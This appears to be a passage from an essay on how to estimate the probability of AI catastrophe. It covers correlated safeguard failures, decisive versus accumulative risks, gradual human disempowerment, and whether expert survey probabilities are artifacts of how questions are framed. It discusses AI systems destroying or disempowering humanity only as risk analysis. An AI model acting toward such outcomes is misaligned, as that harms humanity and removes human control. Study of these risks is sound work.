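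Whether the safeguards fail independently matters even more than how many there are. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI, and each safeguard fails 10% of the time in a careful world and 90% of the time in a careless one. Each safeguard still fails half the time overall, but the chance that all four fail is (0.1⁴ + 0.9⁴)/2, or about 33%. Adding a fifth safeguard of the same sort lowers that chance only to about 30%, because in a careless world it would probably fail with the others.

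A reader can use the four stories without giving them equal probabilities or assuming that the safeguards fail independently. She can estimate how likely the first safeguard is to fail, how likely the second is to fail if the first has, and so on, and multiply the estimates. The list then helps her check that she has thought about each stage. She takes a probability from the list itself only when she has no view about a stage and writes down one half.

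### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

The survival stories concern one route to disaster, in which extremely powerful AI systems destroy humanity. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls such risks decisive because the catastrophe is sudden and overwhelming. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event. She contrasts these risks with accumulative ones, in which smaller harms that people usually discuss as ethical or social problems build up past a critical threshold. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions the related idea of "gradual disempowerment", in which humanity slowly loses control of systems such as politics and the economy.

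A scientific obstacle that kept AI from becoming extremely powerful would block the decisive route, but harms from weaker systems could still accumulate. Suppose the decisive route has a 6.25% chance of ending in catastrophe, as before, and the accumulative route has a 10% chance if the decisive route doesn't. The total is then 6.25% + 0.1 × 93.75%, or about 15.6%. The estimate, which fell when we listed another safeguard, rises when we list another route to disaster.

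Definitions of catastrophe can also exclude the accumulative route. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a catastrophe if more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period are dead by its end. About 0.75% of people die in a normal year. If AI raised that by one percentage point, about 8.5% would die in each five-year period, so the definition would never be met, even though AI would cause about 80 million extra deaths a year.

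*TASRA* (2023) instead uses a decision tree that divides harms to society from AI into six types, which are meant to cover all such harms. The first type covers harms for which no single institution is primarily responsible, and many accumulative harms would probably belong there. The other five depend on what the technology's creators intended. Someone who spread her belief evenly over the six types would give the first a probability of 1/6. If she instead split her belief evenly at the tree's first question, whether one institution is primarily responsible, she would give it 1/2.

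### Whether the probabilities are artifacts

A sceptic could conclude that the published probabilities of catastrophe reflect only how the questions were asked. Suppose, in the model of equal shares, that a researcher's evidence gives no support to an AI catastrophe, so s is zero, but she gives equal shares a weight of 0.1. She will then answer a yes-or-no question with 5%, which was the median in 2023, even though none of that figure comes from her evidence.

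The surveys provide some evidence against this. One question lists five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The same researcher should give "extremely bad" only 2%, because her 0.1 is shared among five outcomes. But according to AI Impacts, the median in 2023 was at least 5% for that outcome, as it was on the questions about extinction. This is an imprecise test, since people favor round numbers and the medians could hide a moderate effect.

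The Forecasting Research Institute's panel provides a stronger reply. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert gives an AI-related catastrophe a probability of 0.08% by 2030. Even if the evidence gave a catastrophe no probability, an equal split between yes and no would need a weight of only 0.16% to produce this estimate. So at least some experts can move very far from one half. If progress is rapid, the median estimate rises to 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100, compared with 2% by 2100 if progress is slow. The experts evidently have views about what would make a catastrophe more likely, whether or not those views are right.

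The sceptic has a stronger case against a probability that someone gets by dividing belief evenly among a list of scenarios, because a different list would have given a different probability and the evidence favours neither list. But a coherent judge gives a fully specified event the same probability however we describe it. This is as true of the event that more than a tenth of humanity dies within some five-year period before 2100 as it is of the colour of the hundredth marble.

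The probability of an "AI-related" catastrophe again depends on classification. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert on the panel gives 15% to such a catastrophe from any cause and 10% to one related to AI. Some panelists thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others considered the main routes without AI substantial risks in themselves. Two experts could therefore agree on the chance of a war in which AI systems choose the targets and a tenth of humanity dies, but still disagree on the chance of an AI catastrophe. The event isn't fully specified until they agree on how much AI has to contribute for a catastrophe to count as AI-related.

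Specifying an event does not determine its probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 forecasters and experts who discussed the danger from AI at length, using a shared definition of existential catastrophe that covered extinction or a collapse to a tiny population or economy. One group's median probability of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% and the other's was 0.12%, though each group could be coherent.

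The sceptic's best answer is therefore that coherent probabilities are easy to produce. Hinton himself told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be possible to prove or disprove. A single 10% forecast does not meet that standard, because it is compatible with the event happening or not happening.

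Many forecasts by the same people can be tested together, and some of the events they forecast may happen soon. The median expert on the panel gives a 62% probability to an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. If such an event happens by then, the median expert gives a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031, which implies a probability of about 16% by 2031. Enough forecasts of this sort would show whose probabilities deserve attention. But people expect these smaller events to come mainly from infrastructure errors and cyberattacks. A good record of forecasting them would support someone's forecast of human extinction only if the two kinds of event have enough in common, and we can't tell whether they do from the size of the harm.
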